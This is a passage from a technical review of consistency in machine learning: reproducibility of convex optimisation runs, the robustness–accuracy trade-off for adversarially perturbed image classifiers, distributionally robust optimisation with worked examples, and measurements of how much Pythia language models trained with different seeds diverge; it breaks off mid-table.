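Every point with y = 1 is a perfect solution, so the solutions form a line. Ahn and colleagues use this problem to prove that differences in starting points can't be removed. The gradient has no x component, so no first-order method changes x. If one run starts at (0, 0) and another at (0.1, 0), they will end 0.1 apart, however long they last.

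The first step of the device is to add a penalty of r/2 times the squared distance from the run's own starting point. With r at 0.01 and a start at (x₀, 0), the new loss is

(y − 1)² + 0.005(x − x₀)² + 0.005y²

This loss is strongly convex. Its only solution is x = x₀ and y ≈ 0.995, so the penalty has replaced the line with a single point.

The penalty also moves the solution slightly away from the line, which in this example raises the original loss from 0 to about 0.000025. In general, the increase is at most rD²/2, where D is an upper limit on the distance from the starting point to some best solution. Zhang and colleagues set r to ε/D², so the penalty adds at most half of the permitted error.

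The second step is to solve the penalised problem with an accelerated method, to a much higher accuracy than ε. On a strongly convex problem, such a method shrinks the remaining error by a constant factor every fixed number of steps, so the extra accuracy multiplies the number of steps by only a logarithmic factor.

Zhang and colleagues bound the distance between two runs by proving that the exact solutions of the two penalised problems are never further apart than the two starting points. At each solution, the penalty's pull towards the starting point balances the downhill pull of the original loss. When the loss is convex, the downhill pulls at two points never drive those points apart, so any separation between the solutions comes from the starting points. If the starting points are at most δ apart and each run stops within δ/2 of its exact solution, the outputs are at most 2δ apart. Ahn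 and colleagues' lower bound implies that this distance can be reduced by at most a constant factor.

The number of steps in the whole procedure is about 1/√ε times the logarithmic factor. If ε is 0.0001, D is 1 and the starting points are 0.01 apart, the logarithmic factor is about 20. Ignoring constants, the procedure then takes roughly 2,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for gradient descent. The advantage grows as ε shrinks.

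The penalty has a more visible effect when the gradients are wrong. If every gradient in one run of the example has an error of 0.0001 in the x direction, a run without the penalty drifts along the line of solutions for as long as it continues. With the penalty, the pull back towards the start is 0.01 times the distance from it, so the pull balances the error at a distance of 0.01.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the penalty on a problem with 100 variables, one flat direction and inexact gradients. The accelerated method converged faster than gradient descent but deviated much further from the path it would have taken with exact gradients. Adding the penalty greatly reduced this deviation and slowed convergence only a little.

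For general gradient errors, however, they could prove only an upper bound of δ²/ε^2.5 on the deviation, while the lower bound is δ²/ε². Their accelerated method left an error in the penalised loss about 1/√ε times as large as gradient descent would have. They conjectured that their device couldn't avoid this, because of a known lower bound for accelerated methods. But that bound is for a broader class of errors than gradient errors of limited size.

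Later work on accelerated methods removes the obstacle. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, study training on many computers, some of which may be faulty or hostile. They list several accelerated methods, including their own, with this guarantee: if the error in each gradient stays within a fixed limit, the method's final error is of the same order as gradient descent's, or smaller. Tyurin, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *LongTails*, used AI agents to find another such method, and the proof checker Lean verified its guarantee.

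Neither paper discusses reproducibility, but a short calculation gives the consequence. On the loss with the added penalty, such a method ends with an excess loss of about δ²/r. An excess loss of h puts the run at a squared distance of at most 2h/r from the solution. The deviation is therefore about δ²/r², which is proportional to δ²/ε² because r is proportional to ε. This matches the lower bound, again with about 1/√ε steps and a logarithmic factor. Ahn and colleagues' conjecture therefore fails for gradient errors as well as for starting points.

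The extra steps on smooth convex problems therefore came from using gradient descent, and a better method avoids nearly all of them. When gradients contain errors, however, no first-order method can eliminate the remaining distance of about δ/ε. The bounds for non-smooth problems also apply to the penalty device, because it too combines only a starting point and gradients. On those problems, and when gradient errors are random, closer agreement does take more computation.

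### Why the proofs do not cover neural networks

Even a tiny neural network can have a loss that isn't convex. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and the correct output equals the input. On an input of 1, its loss is (ab − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give a loss of 0, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), gives a loss of 1. If the loss were convex, it could not be higher at the halfway point than at both ends.

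Gradient descent from (0.01, 0.01) leads to (1, 1), and from (−0.01, −0.01) it leads to (−1, −1), so starting points 0.03 apart produce solutions 2.8 apart. A small penalty doesn't help, because the best penalised solution is still near whichever of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) is closer to the start. With r raised to 2, the penalised solutions are only 0.6 apart, but the loss at each is 0.91, hardly better than the 1.0 at the start. In this example, a penalty large enough to bring the solutions close together also prevents almost all of the improvement in performance.

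Larger networks have many more such solutions. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves every output unchanged. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) notes that training runs generally converge to different solutions because the loss isn't convex. Even agreement between runs wouldn't prove that they had found the best solution, because several runs may settle in the same inferior local minimum, as *Bounding Global and Local Compression Error of Signal Parameterizations* (2026) points out.

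Distance between parameters can also be a poor guide to churn, because a large distance doesn't guarantee different predictions. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are far apart but have the same product, so the two networks give the same answer to every input. Ahn and colleagues chose to measure parameters partly because a small distance between them guarantees similar numerical predictions in many models.

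The lower bounds carry over to non-convex problems, since a method that must work on all smooth problems must also work on the convex ones. But they apply to methods that guarantee a loss close to the lowest possible, which ordinary network training doesn't. The upper bounds don't carry over. Zhang and colleagues note that their proof about the distance between penalised solutions fails without convexity, and they suggest looking for additional assumptions about the gradients that might replace convexity. Neither paper settles whether a network could be trained reproducibly in about the usual number of steps.

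## Proofs about keeping the same answer when inputs are altered

An image classifier can give different answers to two photographs that look identical to a person. In an adversarial attack, someone changes many pixels by tiny amounts chosen to make the classifier fail. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after the worst alteration within a fixed limit, ε. For photographs, ε is usually the most that any one pixel value may change on a scale from 0 to 1, and a common choice is 8/255, or about 0.031. Nobody can try every alteration, so a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out that a stronger attack might lower it.

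Robust accuracy measures both consistency and correctness, so a program that always answers "B" doesn't get a perfect score. Whether a useful classifier has to give up clean accuracy to become robust depends on the data, how much of it there is, and what "robust" means.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task where robustness and accuracy unavoidably conflict. Each example has a label, +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its first feature equals the label with probability p and is its opposite otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn at random from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The curve is centred at η, a small number, if the label is +1, and at −η if it is −1.

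Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The first feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time, and a single weak feature does so about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its centre is three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

An adversary who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can't reverse the first feature, which is always 1 or −1. But subtracting 0.06 from each weak feature of a +1 example produces exactly the bell curves of a −1 example. The average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time.

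Combining the features more cleverly doesn't help. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most

p/(1 − p) × δ

When p is 0.95, robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the clean error. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%, the same figures the paper gives. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, and a classifier that uses only the first feature reaches it.

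The proof depends on inputs whose first feature points to one label while their weak features are drawn from the distribution for the other. These mixed inputs make up 5% of unaltered data, where the weak features give the correct label, and 95% of attacked data, where the first feature does. Because mixed inputs look the same in both cases, a classifier that follows the first feature more often improves its accuracy under attack but lowers its accuracy on clean data. If it follows the first feature on a fifth of the mixed inputs, its clean error is a fifth of 5%, or 1%, and its robust accuracy is a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

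This argument covers every classifier and any amount of training data. The proof never uses linearity, although *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes the argument as a result about linear classifiers.

The trade-off depends on the data, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes it as occurring for some distributions. The adversary must also be strong enough to turn one class's weak features into the other's. Against a weaker adversary, with ε at 0.015 (half of η), the average of 40,000 weak features would still have the right sign 99.9% of the time, compared with almost always when there is no attack.

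Even where clean and robust accuracy conflict, a small loss in the first can bring a large gain in the second. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, when the weak features are slightly stronger, a standard method for training linear classifiers reaches over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training, which trains the model on the worst altered version of each example, reaches 95% on both.

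### Two kinds of robust error

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide robust error, the share of inputs that an adversary can make a model get wrong, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where its answer changes. Every input that the model gets wrong under attack belongs to exactly one of these groups, so the equation holds for every classifier. In the example above, averaging the weak features gives a natural error of about 0.1% and a boundary error of nearly 100%. Using only the first feature gives a natural error of 5% and a boundary error of zero.

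The equation doesn't imply a trade-off, because natural error and boundary error can both be zero. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which reducing one increases the other. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between "positive" and "negative" in stripes of width ε. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but an adversary can move any input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%, the lowest possible.

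The training method TRADES minimises a measure of error on unaltered inputs plus a weighted penalty for changing the output when an adversary alters the input. In the TRADES experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, raising the weight made networks more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. The penalty compares two outputs of the same model, so computing it doesn't require the correct label. It can therefore be used with unlabelled photographs, which are much easier to collect than labelled ones.

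### How far apart the classes are

The stripes cause a conflict because they touch. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether the classes in real image collections come that close. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value. An adversary who can alter each image by up to ε can make two of them identical only if they are at most 2ε apart.

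| Data set | ε | 2ε | Smallest distance between classes, training images | Smallest distance between classes, test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (animals) | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

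For the last two, the figures leave out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can have perfect clean and robust accuracy if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. Their classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An image altered by less than r is still more than r from every member of any other class, and therefore closer to its original, so the classifier gets it right. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 0.106, more than three times the usual ε. They conclude that the trade-off is not inherent and comes from current training methods. Their theorem does not apply to the example of Tsipras and colleagues, whose two classes overlap because they follow bell curves, which have no end.

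But the nearest-member rule needs to know every possible member of each class, including images that nobody has collected. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances in a finite data set don't guarantee perfect accuracy on the whole distribution. For example, if we drew 60,000 examples from the task with 10,000 weak features, all examples with opposite labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, over 60 times the permitted alteration of 0.06, because at least one of the 10,000 random features nearly always differs by that much. This data set would pass the separation test, yet no classifier could combine 99% clean accuracy with more than 19% robust accuracy on new examples. The measured distances therefore prove that a suitable classifier exists for the images in these collections, but they don't prove that one exists for new images.

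Human vision is better evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, note that researchers usually choose alterations too small for people to notice, so people are already accurate and robust classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues reply that models outperform people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile patterns that people ignore. Both can be right, because if people do equally well on altered and unaltered photographs, robustness can't require a classifier to fall below human accuracy, but it might limit how far a classifier can exceed it.

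### Finding a good classifier from limited data

Training may be unable to find a good classifier even when one exists. Morris and colleagues bound the distance between the decision boundary with the lowest possible clean error and the one with the lowest possible robust error, allowing boundaries of any shape. The two are at most a constant times ε apart if the clean boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε apart if it has corners. The proof assumes, among other things, that one label becomes steadily more likely as an input moves away from the boundary.

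That result is for unlimited data. With finite data, the number of examples the proof requires grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten features and an ε of 0.1, the paper's rough estimate is that about 20 billion examples should be enough, ignoring constants, but the proof may require as many as 10^30. Real inputs can have many more than ten features, and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072.

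Raghunathan and colleagues explain how robust training can increase a model's error when data is scarce, even if a perfect solution exists and every training label is correct. Suppose the correct output is a weighted sum of three features, with weights 1, 0 and 1, and the learner picks the smallest weights that fit its examples. Its only example has the features (0, 0, 1), so it learns the weights (0, 0, 1). If it then gets a second example, (1, 1, 0), with the correct output of 1, the smallest weights that fit both are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight is now closer to its correct value, but the second is further away. If the second feature is typically larger than the first, with an average square of 10 compared with 1, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. The altered copies used in adversarial training can have the same effect as this second example. With enough varied examples,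 the learner would find all three correct weights and the harm would disappear.

Neural networks show signs of the same problem. Yang and colleagues trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, and its robust accuracy was about 93% on the training images but only 44% on the test images. The network was evidently large enough to classify altered versions of images it had seen, but what it learned didn't fully carry over to new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap.

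The evidence is mixed on how the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training changes with more data. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) and Raghunathan and colleagues found that this loss shrinks as the training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues saw adversarial training improve clean accuracy when examples were few, mainly on MNIST, and reduce it when there were more. A 2020 theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues might reconcile these findings. As Raghunathan and colleagues describe it, the loss caused by a weak adversary first grows with more data, then shrinks, and disappears with unlimited data.

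The extra data doesn't need human labels. In robust self-training, developers first train an ordinary model on the labelled examples and use it to label many more inputs. They then train a second model adversarially on both sets. For weighted-sum problems like the one above, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the second model's clean error is never higher than the first's, and that its robust error equals its clean error. The proof assumes noise-free labels and unlimited unlabelled data.

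On CIFAR-10, they used 500,000 unlabelled images:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The unlabelled images improved both scores of the adversarially trained model and reduced its disadvantage in clean accuracy from 7.9 to 4.6 percentage points. Limited data therefore explains part of the disadvantage, but these results don't show whether more data would remove the rest. The effect of robust training on clean accuracy also depends on the type of alteration. When the adversary could rotate and shift the images instead of changing pixel values, robust training slightly raised clean accuracy even without the unlabelled images.

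More training data doesn't always improve robustness. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that adding hard examples to adversarial training raises accuracy on hard test examples when they are unaltered but lowers it when they are adversarially altered.

Some of the remaining loss of accuracy may come from the size of the network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) studies how networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. An adversary can disturb one feature by slightly activating many others that overlap with it. In small artificial networks, adversarial training reduced this overlap, and indirect measurements on a larger image classifier suggested the same. Gorton and Lewis propose that less overlap leaves room for fewer features, which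 would explain the lower accuracy on unaltered inputs, but they did not test this explanation. If they are right, a larger network might recover accuracy that extra data can't.

### Which definition of robustness creates the conflict

Researchers also mean different things by robustness. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes three definitions. The table applies them to the striped example, assuming that the adversary moves every input into a neighbouring stripe.

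| Definition | What the answer to the altered input must match | Score of a perfect classifier | Score of always answering "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted-instance | True label of the original input | 0% | 50% |
| Prediction-change | The model's answer to the original input | 0% | 100% |
| Error-region | True label of the altered input | 100% | 50% |

Robust accuracy normally means the corrupted-instance version, partly because nobody knows the true label of most altered inputs. The prediction-change version measures consistency alone.

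Liu also distinguishes alterations that change the true label from those that don't. A lender's model should ignore a change in the spelling of an applicant's street, but it may need to respond to a change in income. If the permitted alterations change the true label, the corrupted-instance and prediction-change definitions conflict with accuracy regardless of the method or the amount of data, because a model that is right about both versions of an input has to change its answer. The error-region definition avoids this conflict because it requires the answer that is correct for the altered input.

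Liu classifies the example of Tsipras and colleagues as a case where the label changes. Each feature moves only slightly, but the altered input typically has the weak features of the opposite class. If such an input appeared in unaltered data, the odds would be more than a million to one in favour of the opposite label. Robust accuracy still counts the original label as correct, which makes the conflict unavoidable.

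If alterations never change the true label, a classifier that is right on every possible input is also right on every altered one, so perfect accuracy is compatible with all three definitions. Liu presents an example in which the labels stay the same and claims that robust accuracy still has a limit like the one Tsipras and colleagues found. The inequality Liu states can't hold in general, because the perfect classifier violates it.

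A model with a small clean error can have a large robust error. Suppose 95% of each class is of a common kind and 5% is of a rare kind, and an adversary swaps the two kinds without changing any labels. A model that fails only on a fifth of the rare kind has a clean error of 1%. After the swap, the rare kind makes up 95% of the inputs, and the model gets 19% of them wrong. Here, correcting the mistakes on the rare kind would improve both clean and robust accuracy.

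## Proofs about optimising for an uncertain world

An adversary who alters photographs changes one input at a time, whereas a change in the economy after training may make the repayment rates in a lender's data wrong for every applicant. Consistency here means that the payoff stays about the same when the world around the model changes. One way to achieve this is worst-case optimisation, which means choosing the option whose lowest payoff across a set of possible worlds is as high as possible.

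### A choice between two actions

Suppose action A yields 10 in a good state of the world and 0 in a bad one, while action B always yields 6. If the estimated chance of the good state is 70%, A yields 7 on average, so a chooser that maximises the average takes A. A cautious chooser that thinks the chance could be anywhere from 55% to 85% compares the lowest average each action could have. These are 5.5 for A and 6 for B, so it takes B, which yields 1 less than A on average if the 70% estimate is right.

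B, the cautious choice, is better if the true chance is below 60%, because A is then worth less than 6. At 55%, B is worth 0.5 more than A. If 55% and 70% were the only possibilities, B would have the higher average only if 55% were more than twice as likely as 70%. Worst-case optimisation ignores these likelihoods, so it selects B even if 55% is very unlikely. In return, the chooser gets 6 whatever the true chance is, while A's average payoff varies from 5.5 to 8.5 across the range.

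Ignoring likelihoods is easier to defend when nobody knows them. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) relates worst-case choice to experiments in which many people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds that might be better. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler developed a theory of such preferences in 1989, and the cautious chooser follows its rule.

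### Guarding against nearby distributions

Robust optimisation in its original form is based only on the worst outcome. In the example, that is the bad state, where A yields nothing, so the chooser would pick B even if the good state were 99% likely. In distributionally robust optimisation, which is less extreme, the chooser considers a set of probability distributions and picks the action with the best worst-case average across them, as the cautious chooser did with the range from 55% to 85%.

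In practice, the set often contains every distribution within some distance of the observed data, and the measure of distance affects what the chooser guards against. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, calculate how fast the worst-case average worsens as a very small set grows. For one common family of distances, the rate is proportional to the standard deviation of the payoff. Another measure, total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For total variation, the rate is proportional to the gap between the best and worst possible payoffs. A one-in-a-million disaster can determine the size of that gap, but it hardly affects the standard deviation unless the loss is enormous.

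### Why a little caution is cheap

With the right distance and a small set, guarding against nearby distributions is almost the same as maximising

average payoff − (δ/2) × variance of the payoff

The parameter δ sets the amount of caution, and δ = 0 is ordinary optimisation on the observed data. In *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) prove that for small δ, the variance of the payoff on new data falls in proportion to δ, while the average payoff falls in proportion to δ², apart from effects that vanish as the sample grows.

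Suppose an investor chooses an amount x and receives xR − x²/2, where R is an uncertain return with mean 1 and variance 1. The average payoff is x − x²/2 and its variance is x². An ordinary investor picks x = 1, which maximises the average payoff at 0.5. With the penalty, the best choice is x = 1/(1 + δ).

| δ | Amount x | Fall in average payoff | Fall in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01% | 2% |
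| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.8% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 11% | 56% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 25% | 75% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 81% | 99% |

The first steps barely lower the average because it is flat at its peak. Moving x from 1 to 0.9 lowers the average by only 0.005, whereas the variance has no peak there and drops from 1 to 0.81. Further from the peak, the average falls more steeply and less variance is left to remove. A very large δ leads to an investment near zero, which pays almost nothing in every possible world and is as consistent as the program that always answers "B".

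Lower variance also makes the investor less dependent on the estimate of R. If the true mean of R is 0.5, the ordinary investor averages 0 and the cautious investor (δ = 1) averages 0.125. If the true mean is 1.5, the ordinary investor averages 1 and the cautious one 0.625. The cautious investor's average therefore differs half as much between the two cases, but the midpoint is lower, at 0.375 rather than 0.5.

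Gotoh, Kim and Lim found the same pattern when they resampled real data. In a model that diagnoses breast cancer from measurements of 569 cases, a δ of 0.2 reduced the variance of the score by about 33% and improved its average by 1.1%. In a choice among ten industry portfolios, based on 50 months of returns, a δ of 3 reduced the variance by 42% and expected utility by only 0.07%.

The last figure makes the cost look smaller than it is. The investor's utility in that experiment is close to −1 for any ordinary monthly return, so a percentage of utility isn't a percentage of profit. In returns, the loss is about 0.07 percentage points a month, or roughly 0.8 a year. That is noticeable, though an investor may well accept it for 42% less variance.

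### The price of robustness

The price of robustness is the performance lost by making a robust choice if the original estimate turns out to be right. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) uses this definition and credits the concept to Bertsimas and Sim, who published *The Price of Robustness* in 2004. In the choice between A and B, the price of robustness is 1.

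Bertsimas and Sim showed how to sacrifice less performance for robustness by planning for only some things to go wrong together. Suppose a project has 100 costs, and each may turn out up to €1,000 above or below its estimate. Guarding against every overrun at once takes a reserve of €100,000. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, a reserve of about €30,000 is enough at least 99% of the time, because some errors cancel others. This smaller reserve covers about 30 costs reaching their worst values at once, instead of all 100.

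How much performance a robust policy gives up depends on the problem. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) compares robust and ordinary policies for controlling a system whose penalty grows with the square of its errors. In small simulated problems, the robust policy did better in the worst case and only slightly worse when the original estimate was right.

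Ignoring uncertainty can also reduce performance. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) tests planners on three small models of repeated decisions. In the worst case, the ordinary planner's long-run average rewards were −2, −1 and 0.1, while the best robust plans achieved 0, −0.075 and 0.4.

Some of the lost performance can also be avoidable. Suppose a third action, C, scores 9 in the good state and 6 in the bad one. Its worst outcome is the same as B's, so a chooser who looks only at worst outcomes might take B and give up 3 in the good state without doing any better in the bad one. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes keeping, among policies with the best worst case, only those that no other policy dominates, which rules out B.

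When robustness still requires a large loss in average performance, changing the problem may help more than changing the method. Gotoh, Kim and Lim give the example of a shop that must order stock before it knows the demand. A contract that lets the shop return unsold goods makes its costs less sensitive to a wrong forecast, which improves the trade-off between average cost and robustness.

### Learning to make robust decisions in sequence

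When each decision affects the next, robustness can also change how much data a learner needs. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that can sample the results of any action from a simulator. The learner must find a near-optimal policy, either for the simulated world or for the worst world within a given distance of it.

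If the learner looks about 100 steps ahead, ordinary learning needs a number of samples proportional to 100³, or 1 million. The corresponding figure for robust learning is about 20,000 for a total variation distance of 0.5 and about 100 million for a chi-squared distance of 1. These figures omit constants and logarithmic factors.

Robust learning is easier in the total variation case because the worst world can send half of the probability to the worst state at every step. No starting point is then worth much more than any other, so the learner has fewer fine distinctions to make. Chi-squared distance measures a change in an event's probability relative to how common the event was. A distance of 1 allows a one-in-10,000 event to become about a one-in-100 event, so the learner has to estimate the probabilities of rare events accurately, which takes many samples.

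So robust policies do not always take more data to learn. These results are for problems with a finite list of states and actions, which are very different from the reinforcement learning of language models.

### When the assumptions fail

All of these guarantees depend on the size of the uncertainty set. If the cautious chooser had considered only chances from 62% to 78%, the worst case for A would have been 6.2, and the chooser would have picked A. If the true chance were 55%, that choice would have led to the loss that the method was meant to prevent.

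A set can also be much too large. Researchers often make it large enough to contain the true distribution with 90%, 95% or 99% confidence. In the portfolio problem, Gotoh and colleagues found that these levels correspond to a δ of 55, 58 and 63, whereas a δ between 2 and 5 seemed reasonable. Such a set guards against errors in every part of the distribution, although many of these errors hardly affect the decision. Gotoh and colleagues recommend resampling the data to estimate the average and variance for several values of δ, and then choosing one of those values.

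Whether it is worse to be too cautious or not cautious enough depends on the losses from each mistake. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) gives a method for choosing members of citizens' assemblies so that the panel stays representative if some drop out. On real data, losses tended to be larger when the method guarded against too large an error in the estimated dropout rates than when it guarded against too small an error. These losses are missed quotas, however, and the result could differ where a single failure is disastrous.

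People who face the same decision repeatedly can adjust their caution as evidence arrives. Suppose a chooser is certain that the chance of the good state is either 70% or 80%, but it is really 50%. Ordinary learning will lead the chooser to favour 70%, the nearer of the two, and to keep taking A, which pays 5 on average, when B pays 6. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) studies choosers who become more cautious when all their models fit the evidence badly. With the right statistical test of fit, they secure the safe payoff in the long run even if every model is wrong, and have no long-run regret if one is right. Their behaviour may be less consistent than their payoff, because they can alternate between cautious and risky actions. When the results of a cautious action fit the models, they become less concerned and return to the risky one.

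For a little caution to lower the average only slightly, the average must also have a rounded peak. Gotoh, Kim and Lim ensure this by assuming that the payoff is smooth and curves downwards. The choice between A and B has no such peak, so the chooser loses either nothing or 1. Dividing the money between them doesn't create one. The average is highest with everything in A, and moving 10% of the money to B lowers it ten times as much as moving 1%, rather than about a hundred times as much, as it would near a rounded peak. Neural networks don't meet the conditions either, because their losses have many separate low points.

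The proof also covers only small values of δ. In the investment example, when δ is 0.1 instead of 0.01, variance falls by about nine times as much, but the average payoff falls by more than eighty times as much.

Independence may be the hardest assumption to meet. If the project's 100 cost errors all move together, perhaps because they all depend on the price of energy, the total can be €100,000 over budget half the time, and a reserve of €30,000 gives little protection. Correlation also makes data less informative. If the outcomes of 1,000 loans have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, they give an estimate of the average repayment rate that is only about as precise as one from 10 independent loans. An uncertainty range that treats the 1,000 loans as independent is then about ten times too narrow. Gambhir and colleagues avoid the assumption by allowing dropouts to be correlated in any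 way, as when bad weather keeps many members at home.

### Why caution can win on new data

In the results so far, caution reduces the average payoff whenever the estimate is right. But an estimate from a small sample is rarely exactly right, and a chooser that isn't cautious treats the estimate's errors as real. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust System Level Synthesis* (2024) describes the resulting "optimizer's curse", in which the chosen option turns out to be worse than it looked on the data used to choose it.

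Suppose the investor doesn't know the mean of R and estimates it from 10 independent observations. The ordinary investor sets x equal to the estimate and, on average, expects a payoff of 0.55 but gets 0.45. Someone who knew the true mean would get 0.5 on average. Investing too much and investing too little both reduce the payoff, so errors in the estimate don't cancel out.

A δ of 0.1 makes the investor respond less to the estimate, including its errors. Assuming the variance of R is known, this raises the average payoff on new data from 0.45 to about 0.4545, or 1%. Any δ up to about 0.22 does at least as well as no caution. With n observations, the best δ is 1/n and the gain is 1/(n² − 1), or about 4% for 5 observations and 0.01% for 100.

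Caution doesn't always raise the average payoff on new data. In the portfolio problem, no value of δ raised expected utility, although the sample was small. *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2021) shows that caution can also lower the average payoff. In such cases, an optimistic choice, which does best under a favourable nearby distribution, has a higher average payoff than the ordinary choice. But it is always more sensitive to errors in the model, and therefore less consistent.

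These gains disappear with enough data. *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) proves that, for sufficiently smooth problems, neither robust optimisation nor a wide range of other methods can reduce the leading part of the ordinary method's shortfall from the best possible payoff. The investment example is consistent with this, since caution reduces the shortfall by 9% with 10 observations but by only 1% with 100.

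*Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lam and Wang, 2026) proves, for a broad class of methods, that an improvement which lasts as the sample grows requires correct information beyond the sample. It also works out when such improvements are possible in regression, which fits a line to noisy data. If the noise is symmetric, a robust method can use a large uncertainty set without shifting the ideal answer, but whether that helps depends on the kind of noise. When the line is fitted by least squares, a lasting gain is impossible with normally distributed noise but possible with noise spread evenly over a fixed range. For the simplest problem with evenly spread noise, estimating a single average, a short calculation shows that the right uncertainty set reduces the shortfall by about 57%, however large the sample. With Laplace noise, which produces more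 extreme errors, the same calculation shows that the optimistic version does better, because guarding against the worst case gives the extreme errors even more weight.

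## Measurements of how much retrained networks differ

None of the proofs so far predicts how much two ordinary training runs of the same network will differ. Researchers measure this by retraining the network with a different seed. Equally accurate runs can disagree on many questions, so the most useful experiments report individual answers as well as total scores.

### Ten copies of the same language model

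*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 training runs of Pythia, a family of language models built for research, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run used the same collection of about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each run at a given size had a different random seed, which changed the starting parameters and how the software packed the documents into batches.

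At each size, nearly all seeds led to similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but the copies often chose different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two models always choose the same option and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, kappa settled at about 0.5. If the models chose each of four options equally often, they would agree on 25% of questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean they agreed on 62.5%. Churn would then be 37.5%, half the rate expected from random guessing.

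Agreement had peaked early in training, at a kappa of about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 steps, when accuracy had only begun to rise. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the copies were all giving the same wrong default answers, like the program that always answers "B".

In two of the ten runs at the largest size, the loss suddenly jumped during training and the final accuracy was unusually low. Their parameter statistics began to differ from those of the other runs long before their scores fell. But reliably predicting the final score required data from at least 120,000 steps, by which point stopping a bad run would save little computation.

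### Models that improve while growing apart

Multiple-choice answers show only which option a model prefers. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) took five of the ten copies at each size and compared the probabilities they gave to every possible next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two models give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ more. If one model gives two words 50% each and another gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence from the first to the second is about 0.74 bits.

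The differences between seeds went through four phases:

| Training steps | What the models learn | Difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|
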